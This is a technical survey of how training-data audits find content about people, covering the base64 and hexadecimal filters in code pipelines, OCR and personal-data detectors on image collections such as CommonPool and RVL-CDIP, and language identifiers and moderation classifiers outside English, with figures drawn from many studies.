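In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) scored each file on a set of "quality signals" and set a threshold for each signal. One signal was the share of characters in long unbroken sequences inside quoted strings. The researchers say such sequences often indicate "meaningless content" such as base64, hashes and web addresses, and they removed files that scored above 0.4. They used the same threshold for the share of hexadecimal characters because, they say, a file with too many lacks code logic. To set each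 threshold, they checked whether the files that only that rule would remove were bad training data.

General text corpora are filtered in similar ways. *Zyda* (Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) combined several public datasets into 1.3 trillion tokens and removed documents with too many numbers, XML tags or JSON separators. It also removed documents whose words were too long on average, which caught hashes and cryptographic keys. In the Pile, an older mixed dataset, the number rule removed 826,063 documents and the JSON rule 566,340. The researchers accepted that about 20% of the documents they removed would be unobjectionable. They exempted the StarCoder data from all these filters because it was code and its creators had already cleaned it. As a result, about 18% of the final tokens, the part most likely to contain encoded strings, were filtered only by the original StarCoder rules.

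### Pipelines from 2026

The filtering rules from 2023 and 2024 are still in use. *The Stack v3* (2026), Hugging Face's crawl of public code, has a training version of about 4.9 trillion tokens. For this version, Hugging Face reused the StarCoder2 filters, including the one for "giant" encoded strings, with small changes. It also removed outputs and embedded images from notebooks, which the unfiltered version keeps.

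The unfiltered version also shows roughly how much material has no recognized format. Hugging Face listed 43.9 billion files and captured the contents of about 30.4 billion. For 14.8 billion of those, almost half, the software could not detect a programming or markup language. These include data files, PDFs stored as text and specialist formats. Hugging Face left their contents out of both versions but recorded each file's location. This resembles the rule of holding back whatever a detector can't read, although the company did it to build a code dataset, not to control the dataset's subject matter.

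*UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) applies the limits of 1,024 characters and 50% to public code, then rewrites base64 strings in most of the remaining file types, but not in plain text, documentation or assembly code. It also drops about 472 million JSON and XML files. Its software rejects a file if more than 25% of the bytes are invalid in the standard character set, and otherwise deletes the invalid bytes. A file in an older character set could therefore lose the last letter of "José" and keep the rest, while a page of Russian would usually be lost entirely. Hugging Face instead tries to identify the older character set, which can recover the Russian. An auditor who doesn't know which method a pipeline used can't tell what text reached the model.

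Several other developers have inherited the earlier choices. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes code data filtered with the OpenCoder pipeline, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a relaxed version of the same rules. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists the original StarCoder data among its sources. Some newer pipelines filter differently. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) reports discarding files with more than 25% hexadecimal characters, to remove binary or obfuscated files. *MidTool* (2026) reports excluding logs, binary data and model weights by file extension. That would remove a click log with a log file extension, but the same records in a text file could stay.

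### What the quality rules leave behind

None of these rules checks what a file is about. A quality filter can ignore a short encoded string in a good program because the string wastes very little computation. But the string matters for an audit if it decodes to a sentence about a person.

The StarCoder2 limits let quite a lot of encoded text through. The base64 version of "Meera bought a ring and returned it." is 48 characters, which is below the 64-character minimum for a match. A string of 1,024 characters, the longest the filter allows, holds 768 bytes, or about 130 words of English. A file can also contain many such strings. A 20,000-character file with ten strings of 960 characters each would stay under the 50% limit while holding about 1,200 words of encoded English.

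Requiring a minimum share of letters doesn't catch base64 either, because letters make up about 81% of a random base64 string. A limit on average word length also misses an isolated string, because one 900-character base64 string raises the average of a page of 1,000 ordinary words by less than one character.

Whether text in Unicode escapes survives can depend on how its language uses spaces. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a paragraph of 171 characters can become a single run of more than 1,024 characters when escaped, which causes the StarCoder2 filter to delete the file. Spaces break Russian text into runs of one word each, and only words of eight or more letters count as matches. A file containing little except escaped Russian might still fail the 25% rule for letters, because most of its characters are digits and backslashes. The same Russian would pass alongside enough English,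 and neither rule depends on what the text is about.

The rules also delete material that the builders of a restricted corpus would want to keep. DNA sequences use the letters A, C, G and T, which all belong to the base64 alphabet, so the StarCoder2 filter would delete a file containing an unbroken sequence of 1,025 letters. Langlais and colleagues' rule removes files with at least 75% digits, which may hold astronomical measurements or purchase histories.

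Documentation for published pipelines generally gives the total number of files removed or the volume for each format. Nobody appears to have published a count of the encoded strings that remain in a filtered corpus, or of how many are about people. An auditor could estimate both numbers by decoding a random sample, since the original files of several of these datasets are public.

### Decoding before scanning

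The obvious remedy is a program that finds sequences that could be base64 or another encoding, decodes each one, checks whether the output is text, and passes any text to the keyword list and topic classifier. Decoding takes very little computation, and the output is a quarter shorter than the base64 string. Most of the computation goes into running classifiers on the recovered text and handling strings that turn out to be something other than encoded text.

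Many ordinary strings are valid base64 by accident. The word "password" decodes without an error into six bytes that are not readable text. The method is workable because it checks the decoded output. If an unrelated string decodes to random bytes, each byte has about a 37% chance of being a printable English character. All six bytes from an eight-character string will be printable about once in 400 attempts, and all 12 bytes from a 16-character string about seven times in a million. An auditor could therefore lower the minimum length from 64 characters to 16 or so without much trouble from false decodes. These figures are only a guide, because real identifiers are not random.

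A pattern search can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms if the matches aren't decoded and checked. Li and colleagues tested a pattern search for secret keys, which also look like random characters. It flagged roughly 1,600 strings in their test files, of which only 58 (3.6%) were keys, and it found 49% of the keys present. Decoding gives the auditor evidence that a pattern can't provide. It would also keep the DNA sequences from being flagged, because they decode mostly to unprintable bytes.

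Checking whether a decoded string is readable text is less reliable outside English. A program that accepts only ASCII characters will reject Russian, so it must also accept valid UTF-8. In many older character sets, almost any byte stands for some character, so random data passes as text. An auditor would need a language identifier to separate real words from noise, but these are unreliable on short strings.

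Encodings can also be nested. A web page may contain a base64 string that holds a compressed file, which holds a JSON record with Unicode escapes. The program has to keep decoding each result until nothing is left to decode. It also needs a limit on decompressed size, because a small compressed file can expand to fill a disk. Whatever exceeds the limit remains unread, so a careful developer would withhold it.

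Some data uses codes that have to be looked up rather than decoded. Wikidata, a public database of facts, can store a statement as three codes, such as Q41309, P:27 and Q171150. For Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues replaced these codes with their names, which gave "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". Before the conversion, no list of names or English words would have matched the statement. Many company databases also store codes, but the table that explains them may be in another file or may never have been released.

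Auditors can't decode encrypted data without the key, and no decoder exists for a hash, which is a fixed-length code calculated from the original data. A model can't read the original text either, so both are less of a concern. However, a hashed user identifier that recurs in a log still links one person's actions, and a model could learn from that pattern without knowing who the person is.

Deleting all suspicious strings is simpler than decoding them, and it makes sense for notebook charts, which a text model can't view as pictures. In other files, deleting every string above a low minimum length would damage web addresses, chemical and genetic sequences, and code with long names. Decoding the strings first lets the developer delete only those that turn out to be about people or can't be identified.

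### Whether models learn from encoded text

Encoded strings matter to an auditor only if models can learn from them, and there is good evidence that models can read base64 when given it. *Base64Bench* found that language models encode and decode it fairly well, although the task is awkward for them because every group of four characters mixes the bits of three letters. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) reports that models given outside documents in base64 still scored relatively well on a helpfulness benchmark, so they could make some use of the contents.

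The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learn to decode base64 because many web pages contain it, and working out the underlying text helps a model predict the next characters. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture about trained models, not an experimental result. It also covers only the skill of decoding, which a model might acquire from a programming tutorial while still learning nothing from the encoded letter in a test fixture.

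The nearest controlled evidence comes from *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of memorization during fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. The researchers trained four models on examples in which the source of a secret code appeared as a plain copy, in encoded form or blacked out. The encodings were binary digits, a simple dictionary substitution and a chained one. The researchers then hid the source and measured how strongly each model had memorized the code. In all four models, memorization with an encoded source fell between the results for a plain copy and a blacked-out one, so the encoded source affected what the models learned, but differently from plain text. Models recovered the exact code much more often with the simple substitution than with binary or the chained substitution.

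The secret codes were arbitrary strings, however, and none of the encodings was base64. Little or nothing appears to have been published on whether a model that meets a fact only in base64 during its main training can later use that fact in English. Researchers could test this fairly simply by inventing several hundred people, putting their biographies into a corpus only as base64, and asking the trained model about them in plain English. They would need a second model trained on the same biographies in ordinary text, and a third that never received them. They would also need to vary model size, which made a large difference in Briakou and colleagues' translation experiments.

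## Audits that read images and scanned pages

Whether pictures matter to a restricted corpus depends on what the developer does with them. A model that learns from images and their captions receives the pixels, so a photograph of a family dinner can teach it about people even if the caption is only a file name. The developer of a text model can drop the pictures in web pages, including those embedded as base64. But many scientific papers, standards and laboratory reports exist only as scans, and developers use OCR to turn them into training text. The output also includes any other text on the page, such as a patient's details on a form, the labels in a figure about a survey, or an email shown in a software manual's screenshot.

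An audit can miss content in an image because nobody opened the image, the OCR program misread it, or the detector missed text that the OCR program had read correctly. These losses compound, so if an auditor opens 80% of the images, OCR recovers 85% of the relevant text in them, and the detector flags 85% of that text, the audit finds 58% of the relevant text (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85).

An OCR error in an audit matters less if the developer trains a text model on the same OCR output, because the model never receives the correct text either. It matters more if the developer trains the model on the page images, or uses a better OCR program than the auditor did.

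### A thousandth of CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions, released in 2023 for training image–text models. Its creators distribute a table of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from those links. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples. When they downloaded the images in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. For those samples they could still search the captions but not the images, which anyone who downloaded the collection in 2023 may have used for training.

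The researchers ran OCR on the images, then searched the captions and the extracted text with keywords and with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source personal-data detector. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, and addresses in 370,000 captions and 1.4 million images. Many flags were false, and garbled OCR text may produce more false flags than captions do, but an audit limited to captions would probably miss many names. Presidio flagged email addresses more often in captions (16,000 samples) than in images (3,000), perhaps because one misread character can break the pattern it looks for.

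Hong and colleagues then looked at flagged images themselves and found credit cards with security codes, driver's licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. They present these as examples and give no total. Presidio flagged 4,100 captions and 2,800 images as containing government identity numbers, but these counts can't serve as a total because it often flagged random digits.

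They did count résumés, narrowing the search in steps.

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| OCR text mentions a résumé, curriculum vitae or cover letter | 3,770 |
| Image downloads successfully | 3,634 |
| Legible document, not obviously about an invented person | 805 |
| Person has an online profile or news coverage that matches on at least three details | 168 |

The sample is a thousandth of the collection, so its 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in the whole. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They treat the lower figure as a minimum because the interval accounts for sampling error but not for résumés that the search missed. A keyword search of the captions returned around 14,000 more samples, too many for them to annotate.

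The last step in the table matters for privacy law, which protects real people, but it is stricter than necessary for a restricted corpus. A résumé describes somebody's working life whether or not that person has a LinkedIn profile. On that view, the better figure is 805, which corresponds to roughly 800,000 images in the full collection.

Faces are far more common than résumés. CommonPool's creators ran a face detector so that the download script could blur faces, and it marked a face in about 25,000 of a random 100,000 images. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on the same images. They inspected the 1,445 images in which only Rekognition had found a face, and 854 showed real people. Scaled to the whole of CommonPool, that is between 100 million and 119 million images with unblurred faces. Even allowing for false alarms, roughly a fifth of CommonPool's images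 show a face, so a developer who wanted image–text data without people would have to discard much of the collection before looking for rare cases.

Models trained on CommonPool images with blurred faces could still classify people by race and gender better than chance, so blurring is not a substitute for discarding the images. CommonPool's creators suggest that the models used faces that the detector had missed, or other cues in the pictures.

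Some of the content was in hidden tags that cameras and editing software attach to image files, rather than in the picture or caption. CommonPool's download tool saves these tags as text. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The researchers extracted the tags again for 5,000 of these images and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had a full name.

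### Finding ultrasound pictures and reading them

A word search can't find a picture that contains no words, so *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started from what the pictures show and looked for pregnancy ultrasounds. It searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with English captions. The study chose ultrasounds because parents often post them online and they tend to include names, dates and hospitals.

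To find them, the researchers used CLIP, a model that converts each image into a list of numbers so that images with similar content get similar lists. They trained a classifier on these lists to distinguish pregnancy ultrasounds from other images. On a test set it was 97.3% accurate and missed 4.0% of the ultrasounds, while a search with written descriptions missed 25%. The classifier flagged 1,364 images in LAION-400M. The researchers removed near-copies, leaving 1,045 images, then checked those by eye and kept 833.

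The error rates from the test set don't carry over to LAION-400M. The classifier wrongly flagged 1.4% of the other images in the test. At that rate, it would have raised more than 5 million false alarms among 400 million images, but it flagged only 1,364 in total. The researchers had deliberately included hard cases, such as ultrasounds unrelated to pregnancy, so the test was harder than the real collection in this respect. The real miss rate could also be quite different from 4%.

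Lohanimit and colleagues looked for pregnancy ultrasounds that the classifier had missed in a batch of 1 million images. They checked 1,872 images it had narrowly rejected and found none. This is weak evidence that the classifier misses few ultrasounds, because it had found only about three per million images. Even if it had missed a fifth of the ultrasounds, the batch would have contained fewer than one missed ultrasound on average.

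They then searched the 833 images for private information in four steps.

1. They enlarged low-resolution images fourfold with software that restores detail, and added rotated copies of every image to help with tilted text.
2. They extracted the text with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program.
3. They gave the image and the extracted text to LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images, and told it to correct the text.
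4. They ran Presidio on the corrected text to find names, locations, dates or times, and phone numbers.

This produced 677 detections, and 191 of the images (23%) had at least one. Two of the researchers annotated 200 of the images by hand to estimate precision and recall. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the true number, calculated as detections multiplied by precision and divided by recall.

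| Detail | Detections | Precision | Recall | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 228 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 400 |
| Location | 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 90 |
| Date or time | 299 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 350 |
| Phone number | 30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 25 |

The method missed about two thirds of the names. Lohanimit and colleagues attribute some of these misses to the name recognizer, which caught "Chole" but not "Jessica", and errors in addresses to poor image quality. They scored the four steps together, so the figures don't show how much each step contributed to the errors, or how often LLaVA-NeXT's corrections introduced plausible words that were not in the picture.

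The researchers had expected hospital printouts but found few. More of the images showed picture frames, couples holding a scan, or baby-shower invitations with the hosts' names, address and phone number. A classifier trained only on clinical scans could easily have missed these.

### What OCR misreads

OCR programs differ widely in how much text they recover. Hong and colleagues transcribed the text in 100 random CommonPool images by hand and tested four open-source programs on them. PaddleOCR recovered 68% of the words, EasyOCR 47%, Tesseract 18% and TrOCR 8%. They used PaddleOCR for their audit, so their keyword search probably didn't cover about a third of the words in the images. The ultrasound study used Tesseract, although enlarging the images and correcting the text would have recovered some of what it missed.

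Scanned documents are easier to read than web images, but the results depend heavily on the type of page. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, ran Tesseract and Amazon's commercial OCR service, Textract, on every page. They had no correct transcriptions to compare with, so they measured how many words the two outputs shared.

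| Type of page | Typical word overlap |
|---|---|
| Résumé | 89% |
| Letter | 87% |
| Scientific publication | 71% |
| News article | 49% |
| Advertisement | 23% |
| Handwritten page | 9% |

Textract and Tesseract produced almost entirely different text on handwritten pages. Textract returned no text for 15,979 pages and Tesseract for 13,833, but only 4,253 pages were empty in both. Where only one program returned text, it could be real writing that the other missed or spurious output from marks on the paper. An auditor should therefore try a second program when the first returns no text, rather than assume the page is blank.

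Because OCR tools can produce different text from the same page, an auditor who runs Tesseract on a corpus that the developer converted with Textract is not checking the text used to train the model. The audit should use that exact text.

OCR errors affect classifiers as well as keyword lists. Larson and Leach trained models to sort pages by document type, using text from each of the two OCR programs. The same model was 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points more accurate with Textract than with the other program. A topic classifier that scores well on clean text may also do worse on scans, though this experiment didn't test topic classification.

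### What detectors miss in text that OCR has read

People had already marked eleven kinds of sensitive detail in RVL-CDIP by hand, so Larson and Leach could test four personal-data detectors against known answers. They ran each detector on the text Textract extracted from 1,773 annotated documents and measured the detector's recall by document. A dash means the detector has no category for that kind of detail.

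| Detail | Presidio | Google DLP | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Comprehend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Age | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | – | 0.82 | – | – |
| Sex or gender | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| Seven other kinds | – | – | – | – |

The seven kinds that none of the detectors supports are place of birth, marital or parental status, home address, home telephone number, citizenship, religion and health. The gaps for home address and home telephone number are partly a matter of definition, because the detectors flag addresses and telephone numbers without distinguishing homes from offices. An audit for human-related content wouldn't need that distinction, but the other five kinds are real gaps for it. A page that gives somebody's religion, health and number of children could pass all four detectors if it had no name or number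 for them to flag.

A detector can't reliably identify a Social Security number by its nine-digit format alone, because part numbers and invoice numbers can also have nine digits. It may therefore look for a nearby label such as "SSN". On paper, the label is often not near the number. Suppose a personnel form lists forty employees' numbers in a column headed "Social Security #". OCR turns the page into a sequence of words, and the fortieth number may come hundreds of words after the heading, far outside the text that the detector checks. Larson and Leach also show a biographical sketch that gives the number in parentheses after a scientist's name, with no label.

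A detector can misread a form even when the label is close to the answer. On one citizenship field, the printed option "U.S." is next to the label, and the person's answer, "Sweden", comes later, after "Other". A program that takes the words nearest the label as the answer gets the wrong country.

A language model may keep this context. It can take in thousands of words at once, so it could learn that the third item in each row belongs to the third heading. An auditor could give the detector the same context by using the word positions that OCR programs record to attach each column heading to the values below it.

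*LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested detectors on 500 pages of invoices, emails, letters and forms, including dense tables and degraded scans. Each page has an average of 24 annotated details. The paper classes 4,315 of these details as critical: names, contact details, and reference numbers that lead to a person through an organization's records. Even the best systems left at least one critical detail exposed on 96.8% of the pages that had any.

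That figure is alarming for anyone who wants to black out the details and publish the pages, but it is less relevant to an audit. The benchmark counts a detail as exposed unless the system draws a box of the right type that fits it closely. An auditor only needs to know that the page contains something about a person, so a badly drawn box is enough. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues also break down the failures by cause, ignoring errors of type. The percentages below are shares of the 4,280 critical details that have a transcribed value.

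| Detector and OCR program | Lost in OCR | Missed by the detector | Found, but with a poorly fitting box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend, Textract | 12% | 13% | 33% |
| Presidio, Tesseract | 17% | 17% | 45% |
| GLiNER-multi-PII, Textract | 12% | 37% | 26% |

Only the first two columns of losses matter for an audit. Across those columns, Amazon Comprehend lost about a quarter of the critical details, and GLiNER-multi-PII, an open model for finding personal data, lost about half. Both used the same Textract output, so most of the difference comes from the detectors. A better OCR program would help only up to a point, since Textract missed 14.6% of the critical details and Tesseract missed 17.9%.

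Models that take the page as an image, with no separate OCR step, often drew poorly fitting boxes, and they varied widely in how many details they missed. When GPT-5.5 could crop and enlarge the page with a programming tool, it missed only about 23 critical details, or 0.5%, meaning that no box covered any part of them. Without the tool it missed about 3%, and the earlier GPT-5.4 missed about 16%. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, missed about 45% and 71%, including details on pages where their output was invalid. These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because a misplaced box on a crowded page can overlap a detail by chance. Still, the GPT-5.5 results suggest that a strong vision model could find many pages that OCR and a text detector would miss. The obstacle is the computation needed to run such a model on every image in a large corpus.

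### What people find by looking

Hand inspection can show what an automated search missed only if people also check images the search didn't flag. In the search for résumés, Hong and colleagues read only images that the keyword search had flagged. That removed false alarms but couldn't show how many résumés the search had missed. Lohanimit and colleagues annotated 200 ultrasound images whether or not Presidio had found anything in them, so they could see that it had missed most of the names.

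RVL-CDIP is a rare case in which people inspected every page. A team of nine annotated the collection for an earlier study. About half of the pages had two checkers, and the rest had one expert checker. The team found sensitive details on 15,956 pages, or 4.0%, including 12,800 dates of birth, 6,125 places of birth, 2,342 Social Security numbers and 60 statements about health. They also found items that a text detector has no category for, such as the photograph on a scanned driver's licence.

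Nobody can look at every image in CommonPool. At five seconds per image, one person would need about 2,000 years without a break. Checking a random sample takes far less time and gives a usable upper limit. If an auditor looks at 3,000 random images from a restricted corpus and none relates to people, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the corpus's images do. In a collection the size of CommonPool, 0.1% would still be 12.8 million images.

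All four studies looked for personal data, a much narrower target than human-related content. The RVL-CDIP annotators skipped people's names because names appear throughout the collection. They also had no reason to mark a memo in which one executive asks another to delay a report, since it contains no birth date or home address. Letters, memos, emails and résumés make up a quarter of RVL-CDIP by label. Even if many of those labels are wrong, the share of pages that record what people said and did must be several times the 4.0% that contain sensitive details.

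The gap is wider still for photographs. A picture of two people arguing in a street contains no text for OCR to extract, yet it may be more informative about human behaviour than a scanned passport. The method that found the ultrasounds could be adapted by training a classifier to recognize people and their activities instead of one kind of medical scan. The classifier would also have to recognize signs of human activity in images in which no person is visible, such as a screenshot of a chat or a photograph of a half-finished chess game.

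## Tests of language identifiers and classifiers outside English

An English detector can miss a Turkish letter even if an OCR program has transcribed it perfectly. Other languages make up at most about 1.5% of the English corpora that researchers have counted, but an English detector can miss nearly all the human-related content in that share. An auditor can use a language identifier to find this text and a multilingual classifier to judge what it is about. Researchers have tested both kinds of tool, and the scores depend heavily on the language and the source of the test text.

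### Spelling and script

Translating the keyword list is harder than it seems because one English word rarely becomes one foreign word. For "sister", an English list needs only the singular and the plural. Russian nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so сестра ("sister") has ten everyday forms. Five of them contain the letter ё, which many writers replace with е, so the list needs 14 spellings. Searching for the first four letters, сест, would cover most of them but would also match сесть, "to sit down".

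Hindi written in Latin letters has no standard spelling. The word for "bought" in the earlier example about Meera could be "khareedi", "kharidi" or "kharidee". A word list in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, matches none of these. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran into this problem in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* with HurtLex, a list of offensive words in over fifty languages. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and their Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, so the list flagged none of them.

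Two words can also look identical on screen but be stored differently. The é in José may be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent mark, and an exact search for one form won't find the other. Software can convert both to a standard form, but that doesn't help when a Cyrillic о replaces the Latin o in "mother", because the two letters look the same but have different codes. An auditor needs a separate table of look-alike letters to catch the substitution.

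Ignoring capital letters and accents in a word search creates false matches. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) searched this way for obscene words in nine languages, using 8.6 trillion tokens of training data for Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland. The French list matched 202.5 million documents, compared with 14.9 million for German and 18.5 million for Italian. Three French terms, "con", "péter" and "bitte", account for 189.6 million of the French matches. But "con" means "with" in Spanish and Italian, "bitte" is German for "please", and "péter" without its accent is the name Peter, so most of these matches are probably not French obscenities.

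The lists also ranged from 403 terms in English to 91 in French, 31 in Thai and 14 in Filipino. The Thai list matched about 300,000 documents and the English one 661.6 million. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues take the low counts to mean that languages with little data have less harmful content. They may be right, but a short list would also lower the count. Thai is also written without spaces between words, so software that expects spaces may treat a whole clause as one word and miss the term inside it. Searches for technical terms work better across languages. Rare chemical names associated with weapons, such as bromopicrin, turned up in substantial numbers outside English.

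### Eight language identifiers on web text

An auditor needs to know what language a line is in to choose the right word list or translator. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on web text. To build the test set, more than eighty volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, read documents in languages they speak and marked the language of each line. The test set, published in January 2026, has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties.

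The researchers scored the identifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 was calculated separately for each language. It combines precision and recall, and is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. An F1 of 68.6% could mean that both are 68.6%, or that precision is 95% and recall about 54%, so an auditor can't work out recall from F1 alone.

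The table compares results on CommonLID with results on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences. Each score is an average over the languages the identifier covers, with their number in brackets.

| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| fastText | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
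| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| pyFranc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

GlotLID, the best identifier on clean text, scores 28 points lower on web text, behind CLD2, an older and faster program that covers fewer languages. Some of the drop may be because the two test sets cover different languages. The average also gives every variety equal weight, although Uzbek has 43,189 lines and Polish has one. An identifier that labels the one Polish line correctly but mislabels ten others as Polish gets an F1 of 17 for Polish.

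Many of the errors behind these scores wouldn't harm an audit. If an identifier mistakes Malay for Indonesian, the auditor still knows that the line isn't English. The harmful mistake is to label a non-English line as English, because the line then goes to an English detector that can't interpret it. The average scores don't show how often this happens.

CommonLID probably contains too few of the lines that language identifiers miss, so their recall is likely to be lower on the open web than on CommonLID. To find documents for the volunteers, the researchers used three existing identifiers, each of which supplied up to 1,000 documents per language from each of two web crawls. They added documents from an older collection that another identifier had already sorted. If all of these identifiers mistook a Yoruba page for English, no Yoruba speaker would have received it as a Yoruba page. Ortiz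 Suarez and colleagues call this a key limitation, but they accepted it because speakers of a rare language would otherwise have to read an enormous number of random pages to find a few in that language.

A cleaning step may have made the test easier still. Many of the non-English documents contained English lines, so the researchers ran a quick identifier called langid.py and deleted the lines it labelled English. Any non-English lines it mislabelled as English would also have been deleted. The researchers had to exempt Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona from this step because langid.py mislabelled too many of their lines as English. An English filter built on such a tool would admit those lines.

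The task was much easier for people than for the programs. Before final cleaning, at least two volunteers had labelled each of 67,625 lines, and their labels conflicted on only 3.2% of them. Over half of those conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. Large language models were not a better alternative. On a smaller sample drawn from all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, slightly below GlotLID's 93.5. On 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID scored 90.0, though GlotLID's training data probably included some of that text, much of which came from the Bible.

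### What a classifier inherits from its language model

Most multilingual classifiers are small programs that use the output of a larger language model. The larger model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier learns which embeddings belong to the subject it is meant to detect. A classifier trained on English will work on Tamil if the larger model gives a Tamil sentence nearly the same embedding as its English translation. But a model trained on little Tamil produces embeddings that are close to noise, which the classifier can't use.

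Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, compared six embedding models while building a filter for harmful text for Singapore's government. They trained the same classifier on each model's embeddings, using text in English and Singlish, the local mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and other languages. They had almost no Tamil text to train on. On a Tamil test, the classifier's F1 score ranged from 66.6 with the best embedding model to 3.8 with the worst. With the model that gave 3.8 in Tamil, the classifier still scored 61.1 in Singlish, so a developer who tested only in Singlish would not have known that the filter barely worked in Tamil.

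### The missing test of a subject filter

A direct test would take a filter that removes a subject from training data and measure its recall on that subject in several languages. Nobody appears to have published one. The classifier in the biology filter described earlier was trained only on English, and O'Brien and colleagues do not report its recall in other languages.

The closest published work is NVIDIA's *multilingual domain classifier*, which sorts web pages by topic in 52 languages. NVIDIA trained it on 1.5 million English web samples and Wikipedia articles, along with machine translations of each into 51 other languages, and scored it separately in each language on a validation set. Its Thai training text, for example, is translated from English and may be quite unlike the pages that Thai people write. Topic labels are also a poor fit for an audit. The English version, *NemoCurator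 Domain Classifier*, has 26 topics, including "People_and_Society", but pages about people would also fall under news, sports, health and law.

Other studies apply topic labels without testing recall across languages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compares the topics of Romanian and English web pages, but with a different classifier for each language. A difference in topics could therefore come from the pages or from the classifiers.

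Tests of moderation systems, which look for hateful or dangerous messages, therefore have to serve as imperfect stand-ins. Fraud and hate have some telltale phrases, which could make them easier to find than ordinary talk about people. But readers often disagree about whether a rude message is hateful, while they would seldom disagree about whether it concerns a person.

### Moderation tests with weak results

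Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hateful statements that contain no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. Native speakers wrote or checked the statements, about 140 in each of eleven languages. The table gives the percentage of statements each system missed in four of the languages.

| System | English | German | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex word list | 60.7 | 83.4 | 100 | 100 |
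| Toxicity classifier | 42.1 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0 | 33.1 | 49.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8.6 | 15.9 | 63.4 | 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 40.0 |

A low figure in this table doesn't prove that a system can distinguish hateful statements from harmless ones. The toxicity classifier missed 18.6% of the Hindi statements, but it also flagged 57.7% of harmless Hindi statements that resembled hate, such as those quoting a hateful remark to criticize it. PolyGuard flagged 57% to 69% of harmless statements, depending on the language.

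A fairer measure is how often a system scores a hateful statement higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. PolyGuard reached 0.87 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, although its developers had trained it on both languages. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the statements were readable. Replacing the small Qwen3Guard with the large one raised the average score in the other nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81 but hardly changed the scores in Arabic and Hindi. An average across all the languages would show a large improvement and hide how little those two gained.

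All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells moderation software, though they didn't test its products here. Their argument that word-based moderation is inadequate suits the company, but they used public test sets and released their code.

These test statements were short and artificial. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead used 540,000 real tweets in eight languages, all posted on a single day in September 2022 and labelled by native speakers. On average, only 0.29% were hateful. The researchers took the best of several existing classifiers for each language, but they found no cut-off that gave both high precision and high recall in any of them. Results were especially poor outside the European languages. English did worse than several other European languages despite having the most training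 data, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences.

The classifiers were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Since an average of 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, roughly one in 22 tweets in that top group would be hateful. An auditor could use a weak classifier in the same way to decide what people should read first, but the other half of the hateful tweets would still be spread through the remaining 96.8%.

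### The same post in English, mixed language and Tamil

Comparing languages is difficult when each has different test sentences. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, avoided this by testing 3,017 posts, each in English, Tamil and a mix of the two. They trained a multilingual model to detect hate in English and set two cut-offs on English posts. The system allowed posts that scored below the lower cut-off, flagged those above the higher one, and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

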